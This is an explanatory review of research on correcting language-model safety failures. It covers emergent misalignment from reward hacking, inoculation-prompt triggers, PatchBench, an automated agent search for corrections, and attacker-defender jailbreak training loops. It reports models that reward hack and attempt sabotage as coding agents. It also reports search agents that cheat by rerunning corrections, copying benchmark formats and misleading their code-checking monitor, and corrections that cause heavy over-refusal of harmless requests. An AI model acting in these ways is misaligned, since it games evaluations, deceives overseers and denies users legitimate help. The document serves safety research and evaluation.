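### From chat to agentic tasks

A more serious gap can appear between how a model behaves in chat and how it behaves as an agent. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning, getting high scores on coding tasks without solving them as intended. The models also became misaligned more broadly and sometimes attempted sabotage when working as coding agents.

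The researchers then applied safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A developer who tested the correction only in chat would have concluded that it worked.

The chat format alone doesn't explain the failure, because the "difficult advice" dataset from the previous section also consisted of chats and still improved Claude's behaviour as an agent. The content of the answers may matter more for transfer than the format, but the two experiments corrected different failures in different models. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training helped.

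### From a trigger to its paraphrases

Some failures appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried to correct such failures by teaching models to respond the same way with and without the cue.

The cue came from an earlier safety measure called inoculation prompting. Suppose a developer has to train a model on data that includes reckless advice about extreme sports. The developer adds a system prompt describing the bad behaviour to every example, so the model comes to associate the behaviour with that prompt. In the experiments, models trained this way almost never gave misaligned answers without the prompt. When the researchers restored it, between 28.9% and 40.4% of answers to general questions were misaligned.

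The correction had three steps.

1. The researchers collected 200 answers that the model gave without the inoculation prompt.
2. In one version, they discarded any misaligned answers, which left about 126.
3. They put the inoculation prompt back in front of the questions and trained the model once through the data to give the same answers as before.

This reduced misalignment under the original prompt by 96% to 100% in three models. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partly, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

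Gautam and colleagues then tried 17 other system prompts. Some paraphrased the original and others hinted at the same behaviour through a persona. For the model trained on sports advice, misalignment was at most 3% on every prompt. It was at most 4% for models trained on bad medical advice and at most 2% for those trained on bad financial advice, except on the strongest generic prompt, a "malicious-evil" type.

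This remaining failure could mark the limit of the correction's reach, or it could be a different failure. A model might follow an explicit instruction to be evil even if it had never learned a hidden trigger. Running the same prompt on the model from before the harmful training would help distinguish these explanations.

Including the trigger in the training data seems to have been important. In *Conditional misalignment*, training on ordinary conversations without the trigger didn't remove the failure, whereas here fewer than 200 examples with the trigger were enough for the correction to extend to its paraphrases too.

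### Harmful variants and harmless neighbours

These experiments mainly measure how far the intended change spreads. A correction can also spread to requests it should not affect. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of spread around each failure.

The study first collected real failures by running 15,314 harmful prompts on eight models, ranking the unsafe answers by how harmful they were, and checking the top candidates by hand. This produced 50 failures for each model. Another language model then wrote 29 related prompts for each failure.

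- Nineteen are harmful variants of the same request: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. The model should refuse them.
- Five are harmless requests with the same structure. If the failure is "How do I get into my landlord's email account?", one of these might be "How do I get into my own old email account?" The model should answer them.
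- Five are harmless requests that reuse the dangerous words, such as "Why do criminals break into email accounts?" The model should answer these too.

The harmful prompts, including the original, produce one score and the harmless prompts another.

Canesse and colleagues used the test to evaluate activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers but doesn't change its weights. Their results show that MMLU, a general knowledge test commonly used as a check, can miss damage close to a corrected failure. They don't show how much damage retraining would cause, because retraining changes the weights.

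| Model and steering method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAST | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 points |
| Gemma-3-4B, AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.88 points |

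In the first row, the model lost more than a quarter of its answers to harmless prompts similar to the failure, while its MMLU score barely changed. AlphaSteer did little damage near the failure but noticeably reduced general ability, so both measurements are needed.

Before correction, each model answered the original harmful prompt but already refused between 18% and 40% of the set built around it. The original failures were therefore themselves sensitive to wording. A developer who tested only the corrected model would wrongly credit the correction with those refusals.

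Separating structure from wording can also help with diagnosis. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless requests that shared the structure of a harmful one, but rarely refused those that shared only its words. A developer who saw this pattern after retraining could add harmless examples with the same structure to the training data.

The same design would have strengthened the experiments with 47 prompts. Wang and colleagues checked for over-refusal on only 30 plain, harmless requests, of which the corrected models refused at most one. This check could not show whether the models had started to refuse harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. PatchBench's harmful variants, however, stay close to the original, so a developer would still need separate tests for long conversations and agentic tasks.

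### What predicts a wider reach

A correction can reach further when the model trains on more examples, even if they come from the same prompts. Wang and colleagues drew training sets of different sizes from the same 47 prompts. With 200 examples, refusals rose by about 4 points in Llama and 2 in Mistral. With 1,600, they rose by as much as 51 and 74 points. Qwen barely changed until it had seen 800 examples, then gained about 45 points by 1,600. A correction may therefore seem narrow only because the model was trained on too few examples.

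Evidence on whether more varied training data helps is mixed. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on one to six topics and one to twelve attack styles. More variety sometimes helped, but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. Anthropic's more varied safety training did help with agentic misalignment. This may be because Egida's topics and styles all vary one situation, a user asking a chatbot for harmful content, and variety matters more when it adds new situations. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

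The model matters as well, but not consistently. After 1,000 Egida examples, the 8-billion-weight Llama was safer than the 72-billion-weight Qwen, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain it. Yet in the A3 experiments, Qwen-2.5-7B responded well to corrections for sycophancy and Llama-3.1-8B hardly responded. Neither result shows that one family is easier to correct in general.

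Some corrections seem to reach further than they do because the model has become more cautious overall. The larger Llama became the safest of the four Egida models, but after training on nearly 4,000 examples it also refused more than 20% of harmless requests on OR-Bench. After training on 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama refused up to 35% of ordinary OR-Bench requests and 70% of the hardest ones. The larger Qwen's refusal rate stayed stable even after 100,000 examples. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues still advise against mixing safe requests into the training data, but in ARES, removing such data nearly doubled refusals on XSTest.

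Corrections may also transfer between failures that call for the same kind of response, though this idea is more speculative. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to give the same answers to harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. The effect of users' misleading suggestions on its answers fell by 58%. Its average frustration score when users repeatedly rejected its answers to puzzles also fell, from 4.50 to 0.81 out of 10. The researchers suggest that sycophancy and jailbreaks both involve misleading context that pushes the model towards a bad answer.

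But this correction didn't make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. On three jailbreak tests, the attack success rate went from 49% to 51%, 34% to 33% and 29% to 37%. It is therefore hard to attribute the correction's effect on other failures to jailbreak resistance. Part of the benefit may come from fine-tuning in general, since training on ordinary instructions also lowered the frustration score, to 3.20.

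A small change in the prompt can reverse a correction's effect. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma to stay calm when users rejected its answers. They then gave it biographical facts about five people, including Hitler and Genghis Khan, to see whether it would adopt their views. A judge scored how well aligned its answers were, from 0 to 100. The correction raised the average score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. In the latter case, the score fell for all five people.

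The researchers think the model had learned to cooperate calmly and treated the facts after the question as an instruction to play a role. They didn't test this explanation. A developer who tested the facts in only one of the two positions would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

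## An automated search for corrections to ten failures

Developers can rarely predict which of several possible corrections will generalise best, and trying them one by one takes a long time. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents search for corrections to ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. The study followed an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude look for ways to supervise strong models with weaker ones.

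### How the search works

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure, trying to correct a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the model with the most room for improvement, so it is unclear how well the search would work on a model that already behaves fairly well.

Four other agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Each of the five then repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours.

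1. The agent reads the survey, its own notes and the other agents' results, and chooses an idea for a correction.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the idea, the training data and the training objective. It can't revise the paper after seeing the result.
3. One monitoring model checks the code against the rules, and another checks that the code does what the paper describes.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
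5. A separate program tests the trained model and posts the scores on a leaderboard that all five agents can read.

Most teams tried between 150 and 220 corrections. The agents learned from earlier attempts, but every attempt started from the original model, so the model never received two corrections in a row. The study is therefore about finding one good correction, and does not show whether successive corrections accumulate.

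The rules banned the agents from writing the training answers themselves or taking them from a larger model, because the small model could then have improved just by imitating Claude. About three quarters of the corrections used answers that the small model had generated itself.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards the score and how the original model had done on them, but they never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the operating system blocked them from reading that benchmark's data. The agents received scores after every attempt, so each winning score is probably a little too high, as the best of many noisy results usually is.

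### The headroom score

For each benchmark, the share of headroom closed is

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the original model's score and 1 is a perfect score. If the correction makes the model worse, the result is negative.

Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores. With three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together.

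| Correction | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 5% | 62% | 34% |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0% | 63% | 0% |

C has the highest arithmetic mean of the three, even though it does nothing on one benchmark. The geometric mean ranks A well ahead, so an agent scored by it can't win by neglecting the hardest benchmark.

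The disadvantage is that a low score on one benchmark can obscure progress on the others. The winning sycophancy correction scored only 26.4% overall, but it closed 67.7% of the headroom on a test of biased feedback and 33.3% on a test about users' personal conflicts. These figures imply it closed only about 8% on the third benchmark, which tests whether the model's answers follow the user's stated beliefs. A developer who mainly cared about false agreement would find this correction disappointing.

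### Results on the scored and held-out benchmarks

In the prompt injection failure, the model obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output. Power seeking here means taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage. Concealing uncertainty means answering confidently without signalling what the model doesn't know.

| Failure | Headroom closed on scored benchmarks | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
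|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from a scored benchmark |
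| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Users pushing back over several turns |

For all ten failures, the correction at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. If the corrections had no effect there and the results were independent, this would happen about one time in 1,000. But beating the original model is a weak test, and some held-out benchmarks were much closer to the scored ones than others. The power-seeking and privacy tests were separate parts of benchmarks that the agents had been optimising, whereas the prompt-injection test used a new format.

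Chen and colleagues also chose held-out benchmarks with the same underlying mechanism as the scored ones. For deception, both the scored and held-out benchmarks involved a model saying something false under pressure. The tests therefore don't show whether the correction would affect a model that lies because it was instructed to.

In the deception failure, for example, Gemma-2-2B could name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but when a passage claimed that the capital was Sydney, the model continued the passage without correcting it. To produce the winning correction, the agent built contrast pairs that differed only in whether a statement added to the prompt was true, so the model learned to continue from true statements and correct false ones. The agent also included harmless formatting instructions that the model had to follow, so that it wouldn't learn to ignore everything added to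 a prompt. The full dataset had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples.

### Testing the corrections with Petri

The next test used Petri, the auditing tool, in which a model improvises conversations instead of asking fixed questions. According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher first writes a "seed instruction" describing the behaviour to look for and the situation in which it might occur. A model called the auditor plays the user, simulates any tools the tested model needs, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then picks out relevant passages from the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

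Chen and colleagues wrote one seed instruction for each failure and asked the auditor to invent a new scenario every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge. The judge scored each conversation on its worst behaviour, and lower scores were safer. On the jailbreak scale, 1 meant a clear refusal and 8 to 10 meant concrete help with something harmful.

Petri scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a failure will occur in use. Anthropic warns that the judge can miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless behaviour, and recommends reading a sample of the transcripts. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family, though this shouldn't matter for the small models in the main study, since none was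 a Claude model. The conversations can also look artificial, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the tested model sees them.

Before running Petri, Chen and colleagues took the leading corrections from each leaderboard and kept the one that did best on the held-out benchmark, which made that benchmark a validation set for the later tests. Petri is the less biased test because they did not use it to choose the corrections. The corrected models did better than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

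They also applied the chosen training methods to larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals and some from a different developer. For example, the power-seeking correction moved from a Llama model with 3 billion weights to a Phi model with 14 billion. The gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted, and the larger models also did better in the Petri audits. The Petri results are again the stronger evidence, because the held-out benchmarks had already been used to select the methods.

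### Searching with a single benchmark

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues test whether the corrections generalised because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. They had one team search for a prompt-injection correction using only the benchmark Open Prompt Injection, then ran the winning correction on the rest of the suite.

| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (used in the search) | 70.9% |
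| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the correction was specific to one benchmark. The two Tensor Trust results support this, but the InjecAgent result, which they chart but do not discuss, is evidence against it. The results may differ because Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent both hide instructions in material the model has to process, while the Tensor Trust attacks come from players of an online game.

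InjecAgent was also the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main study. A developer who relied on it alone would have approved a correction that barely helped against one kind of attack and made the model more vulnerable to another. This weakens the evidence from the ten held-out successes, because each comes from a single benchmark.

The larger jailbreak version of the experiment used three teams of eight agents, with each team optimising for a different benchmark. Together, they trained and scored 453 corrections. The median agent's best correction closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On three refusal benchmarks that the team had not used, each team's winning correction changed the average score by no more than 3 points, with one benchmark improving and the other two getting worse.

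Searching with a single benchmark also encouraged over-refusal. In the HarmBench search, corrections that failed a separate over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. For StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The worst corrected model complied with 6% of harmless requests, below the required 58%.

### Higher scores and safer behaviour

Chen and colleagues also checked whether corrections higher up the leaderboard did better in Petri audits. They tested four corrections for deception and four for prompt injection, with 100 three-turn conversations for each.

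| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner was no safer than the middle correction. The 0.3-point difference is well within the uncertainty of about 0.6 points for each score. On prompt injection, the middle correction had already achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement.

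Chen and colleagues caution against reading these figures as a plateau, though they look like one. Gains on the scored benchmarks may improve broader behaviour only up to a point. The small models may also have reached the limit of what they can learn in half an hour of training. Or the returns may never flatten, because equal improvements in the audit require ever larger gains on the benchmarks. Four corrections for each of two failures are too few to distinguish these explanations.

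The lowest-ranked correction on the deception leaderboard had a slightly positive benchmark score, yet the model became significantly more deceptive in the audit, so a small benchmark gain can accompany worse behaviour.

Benchmark scores and audit results also diverged when Chen and colleagues allowed agents to train only on ideas that a judge model considered surprising. For sycophancy, this raised the share of headroom closed from 23% to 34%, but the novel correction did worse than the ordinary one in the Petri audit and was barely better than the original model. For power seeking, both corrections closed 41%, but the novel one was far safer in the audit. One run per condition is too few to judge whether novelty helps, but the results show that a benchmark score can rank individual corrections poorly.

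### Restricting the objective and the data

Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could change, to find out whether the training objective or the data mattered more. The usual rules, such as the ban on benchmark data, still applied.

| What the agents could use | Best headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, with any data they built or collected | 4.5% |
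| Supervised fine-tuning, with unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning and a KL term, with any data | 18.7% |
| No restriction on objective or data | 26.4% |

Here the KL term can correct behaviour as well as limit drift from the original model. For example, a frozen copy of the original can answer a question without the user's opinion, while the model being trained sees the opinion and learns to match the probability the copy gives each possible next word. These probabilities provide much more information than a single written answer. The unrestricted winner also used activation steering to make the frozen copy less sycophantic before training the other model to match it.

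Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective was the main limit, since ordinary fine-tuning still did poorly even with complete freedom over the data. But each row comes from a single search. In a related experiment, they removed parts of the agents' working environment, such as the shared leaderboard, and the results ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%. They report that repeated runs of the same condition differed more than the conditions did from each other. Some of the 14-point gain from the KL term could therefore be due to chance.

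The geometric mean also understates the usefulness of supervised fine-tuning, which did correct one form of sycophancy. With unaltered public data, fine-tuning closed 41.0% of the headroom on the feedback benchmark but only 1.5% on the benchmark about personal conflicts. Chen and colleagues didn't run the held-out benchmark or Petri on the restricted searches, so the 26.4% correction may or may not generalise better than the others.

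### Losses in instruction following

Every correction also had to pass a capability check on MMLU (broad knowledge), GSM8K (school maths problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions). A correction failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

All ten reported corrections passed the check, but all ten lowered the IFEval score. The corrections for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination each lowered it by between 9.5 and 12.0 points. The reward-hacking correction also lowered the GSM8K score by 10.0 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out only a collapse, because with 200 IFEval prompts it misses most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

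The check could be more sensitive with the same number of prompts. It requires two confidence intervals not to overlap, so if each extends 6 points either side, the scores must differ by more than 12 points. Testing the difference directly would require a gap of only about 8.5 points (√2 × 6), if the errors are independent. By that standard, all five of the larger losses would probably count as real. A developer who needs the model to follow formatting rules or other detailed instructions should measure this loss more precisely before accepting any of these corrections.

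### Cheating by the agents

After each run, a monitoring model searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed corrections, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent reran an unchanged correction, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, the training data copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, the agent tried to mislead the model that approved the code. Some cases fell into more than one category.

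Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to mention such attempts in its reasoning.

### Correcting ten failures at once

A correction for one failure can make another worse, and the main searches would not have detected this. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two week-long searches that scored ten kinds of harmful behaviour together, using models with 32 and 72 billion weights. To save time, the agents optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test in these runs.

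Chen and colleagues scored each correction by taking the geometric mean of the headroom closed on the behaviours that improved, then multiplying it by the share of the ten behaviours that improved. A correction that closed 80% of the headroom on one behaviour and changed nothing else would score 0.1 × 80%, or 8%. An ordinary geometric mean would be zero if even one behaviour failed to improve.

The best accepted corrections scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. The ten behaviours rarely conflicted with one another, and many corrections improved all of them, but improving them conflicted with helpfulness. One correction to the smaller model scored 48.0%, more than twice the best accepted score. Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Over-refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections for that model, and the best accepted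 correction only just passed the over-refusal check.

More searching eventually stopped helping. On the larger model, the winning correction appeared 80 hours before the search ended, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Some corrections scored higher but were rejected for over-refusal, so the limit was on what the agents could find without making the model less helpful.

Chen and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

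Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but this comparison favours the solution because production training had to cover far more than ten failures. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 results on the audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising, and Chen and colleagues report no separate held-out test for this run. They present the run as a weaker model correcting a stronger one, though the two models are close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

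### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best correction beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, Claude closed 85% of the headroom on deception on average across several runs, while the human ideas closed 20%.

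The researchers and the agents were doing different tasks. Each researcher submitted a written plan, which Chen and colleagues implemented, and could not revise it after seeing a score. A team of agents could try about 150 corrections and learn from each result. A human idea that failed the capability check scored zero, whereas an agent whose correction failed could adjust it and try again.

The two averages also measure different things. The 85% is the average for the best correction from each run, while the 20% is the average for six individual ideas, good and bad. When Anthropic compares only the best corrections, Claude's deception correction is only 20% ahead.

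Those two corrections shared the central idea of training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The agent's version added the paired true and false statements. In a like-for-like experiment, either the researchers could revise their ideas after seeing results, or each agent would be limited to one untested proposal.

Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they didn't. In a separate jailbreak experiment, giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts.

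### Further training and failures without benchmarks

None of these experiments tested whether the corrections survive further training. Developers may later train a corrected model on other tasks, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that even harmless tasks weakened the safety behaviour of Mistral and Llama. Chen and colleagues could test this by training the corrected models on tasks such as coding and then repeating the Petri audits.

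The search also needs a reliable and fairly quick way to score each attempt. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when people judge hard-to-evaluate research, optimisation will leave the mistakes they are least likely to notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research. Some new or rare failures have no benchmark. Others may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and a team of agents could not test 150 corrections for such a failure in 48 hours.

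## Repeated rounds against an attacker

The agents in the previous section worked on failures that stayed the same throughout the search. But jailbreaks change, because people who want harmful answers try something else once a method stops working. Developers can imitate this by training a second model, the attacker, to find failures in the model they want to protect, the defender. Each round has three steps.

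1. The attacker rewrites harmful requests so that the defender may not recognise them, and a judge model marks the rewrites that obtain a harmful answer.
2. The developer retrains the defender to refuse the successful rewrites, usually with harmless requests mixed in to limit over-refusal.
3. The attacker trains against the new defender, which starts the next round.

The attack success rate usually falls over several rounds. The defender may have become robust to many kinds of attack, or the attacker may have settled on the kinds of prompts that the defender has learned to refuse, while other attacks still work.

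### From human writers to trained attackers

Before language models could attack each other effectively, people wrote the difficult examples. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues asked annotators to write examples that the current model would get wrong, then trained a stronger model, and did this for three rounds. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

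In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran 20 rounds in which annotators wrote examples to fool a model, using a small set of passages. They also collected examples from annotators who weren't trying to fool a model. On a test curated by experts, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues argued that one to three rounds can fix some types of error without improving generalisation, because so few rounds cover only part of a task. Their result supports longer loops, but the 26% comes from comparing two ways of collecting data, so it doesn't measure how much later rounds improved on earlier ones.

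*MART* replaced the human attackers with a language model trained on the prompts that had worked. After four rounds, the target model's unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7%, and its helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable. Like the 75% fall for Phi-3, this figure measures the whole process, not what each round contributed.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied such loops mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their simplest setup, people collect cases that the current model gets wrong, and the developer trains a new model on a mixture of all the data so far. The developer can guarantee only that the new model's average error on this mixture is at most ε.

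A simplified calculation shows why the first rounds help so much. Suppose ε is 1% and three models decide each case by majority vote.

- Model 1 trains on ordinary cases and gets at most 1% of them wrong.
- Model 2 trains on a mixture that is half ordinary cases and half model 1's mistakes. Its average error is at most 1%, so its error on either half is at most 2%. Models 1 and 2 are therefore both wrong on at most 2% of 1% of ordinary cases, or 0.02%.
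- Model 3 trains on equal parts of ordinary cases, model 1's mistakes and model 2's mistakes, so its error on each part is at most 3%. It shares at most 0.03% of cases with model 1's mistakes and 0.06% with model 2's.

The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, which happens in at most 0.11% of cases. In general, the bound is 11ε², which is far smaller than ε when ε is small.

Shirali and colleagues prove that progress can stall after these three rounds. The developer's guarantee covers only the average error, so a new model can correct the latest mistakes and make others elsewhere. The guarantee for each part of the data also weakens as the mixture grows. With 20 equal parts, an average error of 1% allows an error of 20% on any one of them.

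Labelling errors make the problem worse. As real failures become rare, these errors make up a growing share of the apparent failures, as an imperfect judge model's errors do. A later round may therefore mostly train the model on wrong answers.

Rounds can also be arranged hierarchically, so that each step contains a small loop of its own and the next data collection targets the mistakes that loop's models make as a group. Shirali and colleagues prove that this guarantees strictly more progress than a single sequence of rounds, but it is considerably more complex to run.

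The theory describes the worst case for a fixed task, so it doesn't imply that safety training stops working after three rounds. It also doesn't cover prompts unlike any in the original data, which an attacker can invent. But it does show that a loop can stop improving a model long before the model has no failures left.

### Defences that work against one attack family

The studies below use several attack families.

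| Family | How it produces prompts |
|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model reads the defender's replies and rewrites its prompt |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but explores several lines of rewriting at once |
| Crescendo | Builds up to the harmful request over several turns |
| AutoDAN | Changes and combines prompts, keeping the most effective |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Builds up a library of strategies that worked |
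| PAP | Uses techniques of persuasion |
| GCG | Adds a string of characters optimised to prevent a refusal |

*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, first reproduces the usual success. When an attacker and a defender trained together, the attack success rate fell to safe levels within three rounds. This happened whether the attacker learned by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning over several turns.

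The paper then tests defenders trained against PAIR, Crescendo or AutoDAN alone. Attack families not used in training still had double-digit success rates. A developer who retested a defender only with the attack family it was trained against would have judged it safe.

The obvious remedy is to train against several attack families at once. The paper tries this with different proportions of harmless data and tests whether each model refuses direct harmful requests, still answers harmless ones, and resists attacks across families. No proportion produced a model that passed all three tests. Changing the proportion improved some results but worsened others, so good results on two tests don't make up for leaving out the third. For two of the three possible pairs of tests, some models passed both but were not robust.

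The paper recommends reporting all three results together and adding a "hardened_against" field to model cards, the documents that describe a model at release. The field would list the attack families used to certify the model. This would help a buyer see which attacks the certification left out, though a family name alone doesn't show how strong the attacker was or how many attempts it had.

### Three loops tested on new attackers

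Three other studies report more encouraging results, but they differ in what they tested at the end.

| Study | Rounds | Attacks kept out of training | Attacker behind the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CHASE* | 3 | PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP, translation | New |
| *MAGIC* | Alternating updates, with original and final models compared | GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, AutoDAN-Turbo | New in the generalisation test |
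| *Lifelong Safety Alignment* | 2 | AutoDAN, FewShot, UAT, AutoPrompt, Simple Adaptive Attack | Training partner |

#### CHASE

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker no examples of jailbreaks, so the attacker had to find its own by reinforcement learning. The reward was the quality of the harmful answer multiplied by how well that answer fulfilled the original request. As with the geometric mean in the automated search, one low score keeps the result low, so the attacker earns little reward for an answer that has drifted from the request.

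The researchers first trained the defender, Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning, which raised its refusal rate on the attacker's rewrites from 0% to 48%. They then collected its best refusals, added refusals from another model where it had produced none, and used them with harmless examples for supervised fine-tuning.

The StrongREJECT score measures how well the attacks worked. A refusal scores 0, and a harmful answer scores up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing it is. The table averages scores across two sets of harmful requests. It also includes a model that went through one round of the same training with PAIR prompts instead of the CHASE attacker's.

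| Attack | Original | Trained on PAIR | CHASE, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The model trained on PAIR did very well against PAIR but hardly better than the original model against PAP, which is consistent with the three-axis study. The CHASE defender improved against four of the five families without training on any of them, and it kept improving in rounds 2 and 3. This is the strongest evidence among the three studies that later rounds can add general robustness. But each round removed a smaller share of the score remaining at its start (43%, 40%, then 29%).

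Markasserithodi and colleagues credit the attacker's free exploration. A simpler explanation is that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would work. Their comparison with PAIR doesn't rule this out, although they argue that it does, because PAIR is only one family of attacks. A fairer comparison would train a defender on several known families with the same number of prompts.

The defender also refused many harmless requests. After round 1, it answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and as few as 8% of those set in games or fiction. The original model answered about 91% in *MAGIC*, a study by other researchers who may have judged answers differently. The CHASE defender's score on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

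The paper's claim of no false refusals is based on 100 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, the dataset that also supplied the harmless training examples. Markasserithodi and colleagues report these side effects only for round 1, so some of the improvement in rounds 2 and 3 may come from further over-refusal.

#### MAGIC

In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker first learned 20 known ways of rewriting a request, then alternated training with the defender. The defender lost reward for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests. Some of the attacker's later prompts combined methods, such as a role-play written in another language.

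On a fixed set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. New attackers that could search for weaknesses succeeded much more often. TAP's success rate fell from 63.8% to 35.6%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's fell from 75.0% to 54.7%, a relative reduction of only 27%. In a separate test of multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten strategies still worked for 85.4% of the harmful goals, down from 94.9%.

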